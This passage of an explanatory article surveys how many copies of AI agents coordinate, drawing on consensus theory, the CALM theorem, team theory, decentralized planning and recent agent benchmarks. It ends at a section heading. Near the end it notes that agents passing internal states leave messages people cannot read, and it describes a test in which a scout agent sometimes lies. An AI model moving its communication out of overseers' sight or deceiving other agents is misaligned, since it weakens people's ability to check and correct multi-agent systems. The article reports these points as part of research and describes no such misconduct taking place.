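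Identical weights do not guarantee a match, especially when the copies have different roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to help the other player guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but the players have not agreed what the light means. The first player can instead reveal the animal for a guaranteed 5 points. GPT-5.2 took this safe option about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 acted as if both copies would find the same code natural, but it had no consistent code. Gemini 3 Pro did have one (light on for cat) and could coordinate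 with itself.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Copies that can see one another's choices can follow the majority, so they do not need a focal point. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Half of each group started with option k and half with option z, both meaningless labels. The program then picked one agent at a time at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. The researchers regularly swapped the names of the options so that a preference for one letter could not decide the result.

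For nearly all the models, one formula described the choices. Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. An agent then chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1)

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses between the two options at random. Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The majority tends to grow only when β is above 1. To reach complete agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs a larger β, about ½ ln N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

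In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the evidence for groups of 1,000 was thin, consisting of a single run with GPT-4 Turbo and a measured β well above the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may have much higher limits.

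Researchers disagree about what causes the limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributes the limit to reading. It reports that agents recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but stop recognising a small majority as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, which counts against this explanation. Giving the agents the totals instead of the list could test it. If reading is the problem, the limit should rise sharply or disappear.

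The result is about agreeing on a choice that doesn't matter, such as which of several equally good file formats to use. De Marzo told Öz that it showed "a basic ingredient", not that agents could work together on complex tasks (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026). The same tendency to agree is harmful when agents need to divide up work, since an agent that sees most of its colleagues on one task may join them.

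### Ways to divide the work

The simplest remedy is to assign each copy an area before it starts. Anthropic compared this with letting agents divide the work themselves in a search for security flaws in open-source software. Independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code, while a swarm of 45 agents shared a forum and received the same prompt, which covered 15 projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the swarm found 266 using 27 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code assigned to the independent agents. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, with only 12 flaws in common.

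Assigning tasks prevents overlap, but it requires someone to decide where the work is before anyone has looked. The agents in the swarm could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and they came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The forum probably helped, since agents that read and write different posts soon have different contexts. But the agents that built the ray tracers and compilers could communicate too, so being able to exchange messages is not enough by itself.

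A shared list that copies claim tasks from suits work where new tasks emerge along the way. The list accepts one claim at a time, so the order in which claims arrive distinguishes the copies, as names would. If 1,000 copies all try to claim the first task, and each refused copy tries the next task on the list, they make 500,500 attempts. If a program instead hands each copy the next free task, they make only 1,000 requests. Either way, the copies may have to queue, as Cursor's agents did for their locked file.

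Varying the prompts works only if the variation settles who does what. In Anthropic's game-building trial, prompts that prescribed types of team, or made one agent the chief executive, made little difference. Showing each copy the task list in a different order works better. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, two agents with no special method for dividing work took all eight targets in 41% of runs when both saw the same order, and in 95% when one saw the list reversed. But when the agents had to make the same choice, reversing one list cut their success from 97% to zero. A team that has to divide its tasks but agree on names and formats therefore needs a different task order for each copy and a single written version of the conventions for all of them.

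Staggered starts let each copy see what earlier copies have chosen. With one second between starts, the last of 1,000 copies begins almost 17 minutes after the first. That delay is small for a day's work but large for a ten-minute job. Random delays are quicker, though some copies will still start almost together. In either case, copies should have instructions to choose a task that no other copy is doing, because agents without such instructions tend to follow the majority.

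## How copies agree on one shared record

A shared task list or file of conventions coordinates copies only if they all work from the same version. This is hard to arrange because each copy works from the text in its context, which doesn't update when someone changes the file.

Suppose a settings file has a time limit of 30 seconds and allows 3 retries. Agents A and B both read it. A raises the time limit to 60 seconds and saves the file. B, which still has the old version in its context, then changes the retries to 5 and saves the whole file. The file now has 5 retries and a limit of 30 seconds, so A's change is lost. Neither agent has seen an error, and A will keep telling others that the limit is 60 seconds. Programmers call this a lost update. Agents caused many of them in the small coding teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied.

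Two agents can also clash without changing the same file. If A renames a function while B adds a call to the old name in another file, each change is correct by itself but the program fails. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts the failures of agents with separate private files into 20 kinds. It points out that the protocol carrying their messages has no step for reconciling their beliefs or records.

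### A silent member may be slow or may have stopped

In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson studied groups whose members each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to settle on one of the two. They assumed that members never lie and every message eventually arrives, but that messages and steps of work can take any length of time and one member may stop for good. They excluded trivial procedures, such as always choosing 0, and proved that no other deterministic procedure can guarantee both that members never decide differently and that those still running eventually decide.

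The members can't tell whether another member has stopped or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may still be running and have decided differently. The proof shows that every procedure has a starting point from which both outcomes are possible, and that suitably timed delays can keep both possible indefinitely.

Such a run of bad luck is very unlikely in practice. The result also allows procedures that never produce two different decisions and that finish once delays stay within some limit for long enough. Databases use such procedures and treat a machine as stopped if it stays silent past a timeout. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) describes a system of this kind for sharing model requests among machines. Its safety rules hold however long messages take, and it needs timeouts only to detect crashed machines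 and keep going. Random choices also help, as they do in electing a leader, because they make the chance that the group is still undecided shrink towards zero.

Timeouts are harder to choose for AI copies than for databases. A database machine normally answers within milliseconds, so a few seconds of silence suggest a failure. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, so ten minutes of silence from it are only weak evidence of one. If the timeout is short, a team will often start a second agent on a job that the first is still doing, but if it is long, a job may sit abandoned for an hour. The software that runs an agent can regularly signal that the agent is still running, but this does not show that the agent is making progress.

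### When the network splits

Suppose a thousand copies work in two data centres, each with its own replica of the task list, and the link between the centres fails. A copy in the first centre claims task 12, and then a copy in the second asks whether task 12 is free. The second centre's replica still lists the task as free, so it can either give that wrong answer or delay its reply until the link is restored.

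Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability when the network may lose any number of messages. In their terms, a system is consistent if every read returns the latest value written, as though only one replica existed, and available if every request to a working machine gets an answer. Hellerstein notes in *Complete CALM* (2026) that people often quote this result as a general law of distributed systems, although the proof covers only stored values that must be consistent in this strict sense.

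A system can have both properties while the network is connected. During a split, it can still give answers that may be out of date, or continue with work that updates from the other side could not invalidate. A team that keeps its record in one database in one data centre will rarely have to choose between them, but any copy that loses its connection to the database has to wait or guess.

### Members that send false messages

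In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease considered a worse kind of fault, in which a faulty member may send anything, including different messages to different members. Suppose a lead tells agent A to use one file format, and agent B tells A that the lead told it to use another. A cannot tell whether the lead gave contradictory orders or B misreported what the lead said. Three members therefore cannot cope with one faulty member, but four can, because A can compare reports from two colleagues.

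In general, a team needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so a team of a thousand can tolerate 333. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, set out the conditions: members exchange messages in synchronised rounds, every member can reach every other, and the channels are reliable and show who sent each message. Exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds, so a team tolerating 333 faulty members would need at least 334.

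The limit of 3f + 1 disappears if members can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, because A and B can then show each other the lead's signed orders and see that they conflict. Members that merely stop are also easier to deal with. With workable timeouts, a group can continue as long as more than half of its members are running. But the members can still agree on a wrong value, and if all the copies share a fault, there is no sound majority to outvote it.

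### Conclusions that later news cannot overturn

Much of a team's work does not require agreement at all. The computer scientist Joseph Hellerstein proposed a test for such work in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it. It is called the CALM theorem, for "consistency as logical monotonicity". As Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, state it, a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program P is monotonic if, for any sets of inputs S and T,

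S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

More input can add conclusions but never remove one. "Consistently" means that the outcome is the same whatever order the messages arrive in. "Coordination" means the messages that machines must exchange even when one of them already holds all the data, because that machine must still confirm that nothing is missing.

Suppose a thousand agents search for security flaws and add what they find to a pool. No agent has to wait for another, because new entries leave earlier ones in place and neither duplicates nor the order of arrival affects the final set. But a single message still on its way can overturn the conclusion that nobody else is working on a flaw. To be certain of that conclusion, an agent needs an answer from all 999 others, or a list that every agent must write to before starting work on a flaw. Likewise, an agent can safely announce that somebody has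 found a solution, but it needs coordination before it announces that the search is complete.

Programmers can sometimes rewrite a task so that more of it is monotonic. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping cart that records deletions in a second growing list, so its replicas can accept additions and deletions in any order. At checkout, the customer's browser sends a list of its earlier requests, and each replica waits until it has processed every request on the list. Similarly, a team of copies could add a withdrawal note for each mistaken finding, and each agent could finish by posting a count of its entries. The agent that writes the final report would then know when it had every entry, provided it knew who was on the team.

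Hellerstein and Alvaro cite work showing that fast data stores on machines with many processors can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. A store that avoided this waiting ran more than a hundred times as fast.

The original proof covers machines that run programs written as database queries and exchange messages with unpredictable delays. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half fails when machines work in shared rounds and broadcast their messages. The disagreement is partly about what counts as coordination, since Hellerstein and Alvaro include waiting for the end of a shared round. Hellerstein's 2026 paper extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes. Electing a leader is one such task, and it still needs coordination because choosing one candidate permanently rules out the others.

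For AI copies, a more practical limit of the theorem is that it can guarantee that all copies end up with the same pool of findings, but not that they interpret it the same way. The next entry in the pool may overturn a conclusion such as "the likely cause is a memory fault."

### Tests of agreement among AI agents

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can carry out classic coordination tasks by exchanging messages. It connected 4, 8 or 16 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours. In the consensus task, all agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. In leader election, exactly one agent had to declare itself the leader. In colouring, each agent had to choose a group that none of its neighbours chose, and there were enough groups to make this possible. A run counted as solved only if every agent's answer met the task's conditions.

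| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 14% |

The agents had different names, which makes electing a leader much easier. The agents did worse at colouring, partly because they settled on a strategy too late or followed one without telling their neighbours. In a separate test with up to 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success fell to nearly zero on all the tasks. The strict scoring explains some of this fall, because a larger team is more likely to include at least one agent with a wrong answer.

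In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the colouring task and two others with 16 agents, and compared the agents with an ordinary program. The program solved every case, while agents running small Llama and Qwen models solved none. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at colouring when it received parts of the program's method as pseudocode (a program outline in near-English). But in a task where agents had to form pairs, it did worse with the full method than with no help.

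Agents sometimes fail at even simpler tasks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in teams of 4, 8 or 16 a starting number between 0 and 50. The agents, which ran Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of these starting numbers. None was faulty, and none had a reason to prefer one number to another. They succeeded in 41.6% of the 600 runs, with 46.6% for teams of four and 33.3% for teams of sixteen. Most of the failed runs reached the round limit. Telling agents that malicious members might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. The 1985 impossibility result cannot explain these failures, because every message arrived on time. If each agent had chosen the lowest starting number, they would all have agreed after one round.

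Anand and Pappas added malicious agents to a similar game with 15 honest ones, all running a small Llama model. In theory, a suitable procedure can cope with up to seven malicious agents. With only two, the honest agents agreed in one to seven of every ten runs, depending on the batch. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before the agents saw them, the honest agents agreed every time. This filter was bound to catch the malicious agents' proposals because they had instructions to propose extreme numbers. It might miss malicious agents that proposed plausible numbers.

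Large teams do poorly when agents also have to calculate something from scattered data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 kinds of calculation among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's average success rate fell from 61.2% with 2 agents to 18.1% with 100. The amount of data grew with the team, so larger teams also had harder problems. But some failures were plainly failures to agree. In one run, 86 of 100 agents submitted the same checksum, and the other 14 submitted eleven different ones. Shared files did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with shared files than with messages, and the other two models did better with them than with broadcasting but worse than with direct messages.

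Nearly all these results come from small models or models released by 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) tested somewhat newer models, and its teams reached consensus after 9 rounds with GPT-5.4-Mini and 11 with Claude Opus 4.8. When agents could message only their neighbours in a ring, they needed 17 rounds with GPT-5.4-Mini and 13 with Claude Opus 4.8.

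### Locks, transactions and version control

The tests suggest leaving agreement to ordinary software where possible. If a thousand copies keep their record in a database that runs on five machines, only those five machines have to agree with one another, and the database keeps working if two of them stop. The copies send requests to the database, but they still have to avoid lost updates, and each way of doing so has a drawback.

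A lock lets one agent at a time read and change a file, while the others wait. An agent may stop while holding a lock, so locks usually expire. But an agent that was only slow could later save out-of-date work. To prevent this, the record can number each lock and reject changes that carry an old number.

A database transaction is a group of reads and changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Some databases use locks, which make others wait until a transaction finishes. Others let everyone work at once, check at the end whether anything an agent relied on has changed, and make the agent start again if it has. This second method, called optimistic control, works well when clashes are rare. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in agent teams, argues that neither method suits AI agents as it stands. Database transactions take microseconds, but a model takes seconds or minutes to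 respond, so locks block others for too long and restarts waste a lot of computation.

*CoAgent* (2026) proposes that an agent should instead repair only the part of its work affected by a clash. Suppose ten agents start changing one file at the same time, each change takes ten minutes, and all the changes clash. If a repair takes one minute, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Last change saved after | Total working time |
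|---|---|---|
| Lock the file for the whole job | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Check at the end, start again after a clash | 100 minutes | 550 minutes |
| Check at the end, repair after a clash | 19 minutes | 145 minutes |

If none of the changes clashed, all ten agents could finish in ten minutes by checking at the end, but they would still need 100 minutes with the lock.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks when wasting computation is worse than missing a contribution. In its tests, when one agent edited a text and another reviewed it, both locks and end-of-job checks discarded the reviewer's change in every session. The paper also points out that a common type of end-of-job check examines only what an agent writes to the database, so it misses cases where an agent reads an old entry, writes nothing, and tells another agent to act on it.

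Agents also have to learn about each other's changes. According to *Token Coherence* (2026), the common software for agent teams resends the whole updated document to every agent that might need it. If a thousand agents share a 10,000-token document and each changes it once, together they could read about 10 billion tokens. If each agent read the document only before making its own change, the total would be 10 million, but agents would work from older versions between reads.

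With version control, which programmers use for shared code, each agent changes its own copy of the files, and a program merges the changes later. Agents don't have to wait for each other while working, and changes to separate parts of a file usually both survive. If two agents change the same lines, somebody has to choose between the changes. The merging program won't detect that one agent renamed a function that another still calls by its old name, so the team has to test the merged code. If each test takes five minutes and changes go in one at a time, the team can merge at most twelve changes an hour, and one change from each of a thousand agents would take more than 83 hours. Testing changes in batches is faster, but when a batch fails, somebody has to find out which change or combination of changes caused the failure.

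## What team theory says about copies with one goal and different information

Each copy knows things that it has not written in the shared record. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) began the economic theory of the team problem, in which members share a goal but have different information. He developed the theory further with the economist Roy Radner.

### One payoff and separate observations

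In a team problem, each member i makes an observation yᵢ, which reveals something about the state of the world, x. The member then takes an action aᵢ. Everyone receives the same payoff u, which depends on the state and on all the actions. Before anybody observes anything, the team chooses a rule αᵢ for each member, which gives an action for every possible observation. The best rules maximise the expected payoff

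E[u(x, α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ))]

Suppose two copies manage an online service, one in Europe and one in Asia. Each decides how many more or fewer servers than usual to rent in its region. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which demand in the two regions differs from normal, and a₁ and a₂ the changes in the number of servers. Each copy sees only its own region's demand, and the payoff is

2(x₁a₁ + x₂a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

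The first term rewards each copy for following demand, and the two squared terms are the cost of making changes. The last term raises the cost when both copies change in the same direction and lowers it when they change in opposite directions. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two decisions affect each other. When q is close to 1, the total cost depends almost entirely on the sum of the two changes, so moving servers from one region to the other is cheap. *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions* (Kriebel, 1968) applies the theory to problems of this type, in which the payoff is a quadratic function of actions and circumstances.

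Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The first copy does best by choosing a₁ = x₁ − q·E[a₂], where E[a₂] is the action it expects from the second. The first copy learns nothing about the other region from its own observation, so this expectation is the same whatever it sees. Likewise, the second copy does best by choosing a₂ = x₂ − q·E[a₁], and both rules can hold only if both expectations are 0. Each copy therefore sets its action equal to its own demand, a₁ = x₁ and a₂ = x₂, and the expected payoff is 2σ².

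If the copies tell each other what they have seen, each can allow for the other's actual choice. The best actions are then

a₁ = (x₁ − q·x₂)/(1 − q²) and a₂ = (x₂ − q·x₁)/(1 − q²)

and the expected payoff rises to 2σ²/(1 − q²). If only the first copy reports to the second, the team gets exactly half of the gain.

| q | No messages | One copy reports | Both report | Gain from full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
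| 0 | 2.00σ² | 2.00σ² | 2.00σ² | none |
| 0.1 | 2.00σ² | 2.01σ² | 2.02σ² | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.00σ² | 2.33σ² | 2.67σ² | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2.00σ² | 6.26σ² | 10.53σ² | 426% |

At q = 0.9, the payoff with full sharing is about 5.3 times as large as without it. Suppose demand in each region is either 10 above or 10 below normal. If both regions are 10 above, copies that don't talk add 10 servers each and earn a payoff of 20, while copies that talk add about 5 each and earn 105. If Europe is 10 above and Asia 10 below, copies that don't talk earn 380, while copies that talk can shift 100 servers from Asia to Europe and earn 2,000. Most of the gain comes from large shifts that would be too risky for a copy that didn't know what the other was doing.

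Messages also help less if the copies have seen similar things. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, each copy could work out the other's action, and messages would add nothing at any value of q.

This suggests dividing a project so that the parts affect one another as little as possible. Epoch AI argues that teams of agents offer large gains only when a task splits into parts that need little shared context. It expects most economically important tasks to split this way but calls the actual share an open problem.

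### When an action is also a message

In this example, the best rules without messages were simple, since each copy just matched its own demand. Radner proved that rules of this kind, called linear, are optimal whenever the payoff is quadratic and all the random quantities follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. But according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

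Radner's result also requires that no member's action changes what another member sees. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much can change without this condition. In his problem, a number starts at a random value, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Member 1 sees the number exactly and can shift it. Member 2 sees the shifted number with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is 1, and can then subtract any amount. The team's penalty is 0.04 times the square of the shift, plus the square of whatever remains after the subtraction. The penalty is quadratic and every random quantity is normal, so linear rules looked like the natural choice.

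The best linear rules give an average loss of 0.96. Witsenhausen had member 1 shift every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. If member 2 then sees 4.3, it can be almost certain that the true value is 5, so it subtracts 5. The average loss falls to 0.404, nearly all of it from member 1's shifts. Kron, Gattami and colleagues reduced it to 0.167 in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) by having member 1 move the number to the nearest of several slightly sloped steps. Member 1 uses its action partly to signal the number's value to member 2. If it could send a message without adding to the loss, it would leave the number alone and tell member 2 what to subtract, and the loss would be zero.

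The problem has only two members and one decision each, yet researchers looked for an exact solution for more than fifty years. Lu and Li (2026) proved when linear rules are best in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. If the starting number has a standard deviation of 5, linear rules are best only if the penalty for shifting it is about a hundred times as large as in Witsenhausen's example. When linear rules are not best, no formula from a very broad class, which includes all the usual algebraic ones, describes member 1's best rule exactly. Simple rules may still come very close to the lowest possible total penalty.

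An AI copy is in member 1's position when a later copy will see its changes to a program but not its reasons for making them. A clear function name or an extra test may not help with the current task but still save the next copy an hour. To choose its changes well, the first copy has to consider what the next one will conclude from them.

### Planning for members who see different things

Real projects involve many decisions, and each one changes what members see later. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) studies how hard it is to plan for such a team. The planner knows the possible states of the world, the probable effects of each combination of actions, and what each member might observe. The planner has to give every member a rule for choosing actions over a fixed number of steps, and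 the members cannot talk while they carry out the plan.

Suppose each member sees one of two signals at each of ten steps and then picks one of two actions. A member's rule must specify an action for each of 2,046 possible signal histories, so there are 2^2,046 possible rules, a number with 616 digits. A single agent has just as many rules to choose from, but it can track how probable each hidden state is, given what it has seen, and plan from those probabilities. A team has no such common estimate, so each member's best action depends on what the others may have seen and which actions their rules assign in response.

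Bernstein and colleagues used a tiling puzzle to prove how hard it is to plan for agents with one goal and different information. Two agents each receive a random position in a huge grid and must name a type of tile for it without knowing the other's position. They fail if their positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit together, if their positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if an agent at the corner square names the wrong starting tile. A grid with a million rows and a million columns has a trillion squares, but the puzzle takes only 80 random bits to set up. To be certain of success, the agents must in effect have agreed beforehand on a tiling of the entire grid. If they could tell each other their positions, they would only need two tiles that fit.

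The planning problem for two or more agents with one goal and different information is complete for a complexity class called NEXP, so no method can solve all such problems in time that grows only as a power of their size. The best general method probably needs time that grows doubly exponentially, as 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential. These limits apply to any planner, including a more intelligent model.

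Communication changes the result if messages are instant, accurate and use no resources. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, proved that a team with such messages can do no better than to have every member report everything it observes. All members then know the same things, so the team can plan as a single agent would.

| What the team can observe | Messages may have a cost | Messages are free |
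|---|---|---|
| Even the combined observations may leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete, as for one agent that cannot see the whole state |
| The combined observations always reveal the state | highly intractable without messages | P-complete, as for one agent that sees everything |

A problem in P can be solved in time that grows only as a power of its size. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows in the same way, but it may take exponential time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the step from PSPACE to NEXP as the result of having no common belief about the state, and as the reason for designing systems that make observations public.

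Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not make any of the classes of problem they studied easier in the worst case. Some classes were easier than others, such as those where one member's actions do not affect another's surroundings. For some of these easier classes, their methods find the best plan in polynomial time. So dividing the work well can help more than letting members communicate.

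All these results concern finding the best possible plan in the hardest cases. Most teams need only a good plan, and most projects don't resemble the tile puzzle. Still, the theory shows that a shared goal and plenty of intelligence are not enough to make copies act as one agent. They would also need complete communication that uses no resources, but in a large team it takes a great deal of them.

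### The cost of reading everything

Suppose each of 1,000 copies posts 1,000 tokens an hour, about a page and a half. Claude Fable 5.2 can write that much in ten seconds. But to know everything the others have posted, each copy has to read 999,000 tokens an hour, which would fill Fable's whole context. The team writes one million tokens an hour and reads almost a billion. In a team of ten, each copy has to read only 9,000 tokens an hour, so a small team can often share everything.

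Shortening the posts reduces the reading only in proportion. If each of a thousand copies posted 100 tokens an hour, each would still have to read about 100,000 tokens an hour, and the posts would leave out most of what the copies had learned. Reading also uses computation that could otherwise go to the work.

Alternatively, some copies could read on behalf of others. Every ten copies could report to a lead, who condenses their 10,000 tokens to 1,000. Every ten leads would then report to a higher lead in the same way, and one copy at the top would combine the last ten summaries. This takes 111 leads, and none of them reads more than about 10,000 tokens an hour from below. If everyone then reads the top summary, the whole team reads about 2.2 million tokens instead of a billion. But the top summary has an average of only one token for each of the 1,000 original reports.

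### Why hierarchies follow, and what they lose

Economists had reached a similar design by treating managers as processors. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, assumed that each manager can handle a limited amount of information at a time. He asked which networks need the fewest managers for a given delay between receiving information and acting on it.

*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) explains his fastest design with the task of finding the best of N options. The P managers first divide the options equally, and each finds the best in its own share. Half of the managers then each pass their choice to a manager in the other half, who compares it with their own and keeps the better one. The managers who received a choice repeat this step among themselves until one is left. If a manager handles one option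 per minute, this takes N/P + log₂P minutes. If all the other managers instead report directly to one boss, the task takes N/(P − 1) + P − 1 minutes. For 1,024 options, the times are as follows.

| Managers | Radner's hierarchy | One boss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37 minutes | about 64 minutes |
| 256 | 12 minutes | about 259 minutes |
| 512 | 11 minutes | about 513 minutes |

A team with one boss gets slower as it grows because the boss has to read every result. In Radner's hierarchy, every manager, including the one who ends up at the top, starts by working through a share of the options.

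Schulte and Grüner asked what happens if managers make mistakes. If each comparison has a 5% chance of eliminating the better option, their formula implies that Radner's hierarchy picks the best of 1,024 options 60% of the time with 512 managers and 37% with 32. A single manager who goes through the whole list picks it only 2% of the time, because the best option usually has to survive hundreds of comparisons. Here the faster organisation also makes better decisions. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for identical copies.

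Radner's hierarchy loses nothing useful if the managers make no mistakes, because a lead needs only one result from each subordinate to find the best option or add up a total. Many questions about a project need more than that. If the team wants to know whether any two findings contradict each other, a lead who passes on only the most important finding may drop one half of the contradiction. In the server example, a summary that reports normal total demand hides the fact that Europe needs servers and Asia has too many, which is why sharing was valuable.

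In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) model agents who need time to absorb the information others send them. Agents can reduce this time by specialising in one type of information, but then they have to communicate more with the others. The most efficient networks are centralised, and members delegate work to subordinates only when they are overloaded. For AI copies, this favours adding a layer of leads only once the existing lead has too much to read. A copy whose context already covers one part of a program is a specialist in the model's sense, because it can understand short messages about that part that other copies would find obscure.

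Hierarchies also lose time. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied a firm that sets its output by forecasting the total demand from many sales offices. Adding up the forecasts takes time, so the more recent news the firm uses from one office, the less it can use from others. A large firm can't avoid this by copying the methods of many small ones, because it still has to combine their forecasts. Size also has advantages, since independent changes in demand partly cancel out and news from one office may help to predict demand at another. Whether a larger organisation does better depends on whether these advantages outweigh the effects of delay.

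*Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* presents a related model, in which the best size for a hierarchy shrinks when the environment changes faster and grows when managers process information faster. Fast copies could therefore support larger hierarchies than people can, as long as their surroundings don't speed up as much as they do.

### Passing internal states instead of text

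Copies might also save effort by putting less into words. Normally one agent writes a message, and the next has to compute its own intermediate results from it. An agent with identical weights can use the sender's results directly, so the sender writes less and the receiver reads less.

Jiaru Zou and colleagues tested this in 2025 with LatentMAS, a method in which small teams of agents reason and communicate through internal states, without extra training. These agents produced 71 to 84% fewer tokens than agents that exchanged text, finished about four times as fast, and were somewhat more accurate. Also in 2025, Tianyu Fu and colleagues published Cache-to-Cache, which trains a small network to convert one model's intermediate results into a form that a different model can use. It was roughly 3 to 5% more accurate than communication by text and about twice as fast.

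These savings are useful for a few agents that pass work along, but they do not solve the reading problem for a thousand agents. The results still take up space in the receiver's memory, and the receiver still has to find what matters among them. Because the results for each token depend on the text before it, joining the states of two copies does not produce the state of one copy that has read both reports. People also cannot read these states, which would make it harder for them to check what the agents tell one another.

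### Four agents with different facts

Even a team that can share everything may not do so. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with a type of task psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 such groups for each model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

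Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models succeeded in 17 to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded in 31%, if a two–two tie counted as a failure. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it.

The effort of communicating cannot explain the gap, because four agents can easily read one another's facts. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem implies that a group that shared everything and used it well would have matched the single agent. Anthropic compares the result with studies of people in which group discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. Members either never mention the facts that only they have or do not insist on them once the others seem to agree. The success rates do not show which of these was the main problem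 for the agents. Mythos 5's large lead suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem, at least in groups of four.

Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter might help, but it could also make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

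A safer remedy is to change the procedure so that all four agents list their facts before any of them gives an opinion, and one agent then decides from the complete list. That agent is in almost the same position as the single agent that was nearly always right. With a thousand agents, the full list would fill the deciding agent's context. They would have to leave some facts out, and an agent often can't tell whether a fact is decisive until it knows what the others have seen.

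## Shared mistakes and the value of one more copy

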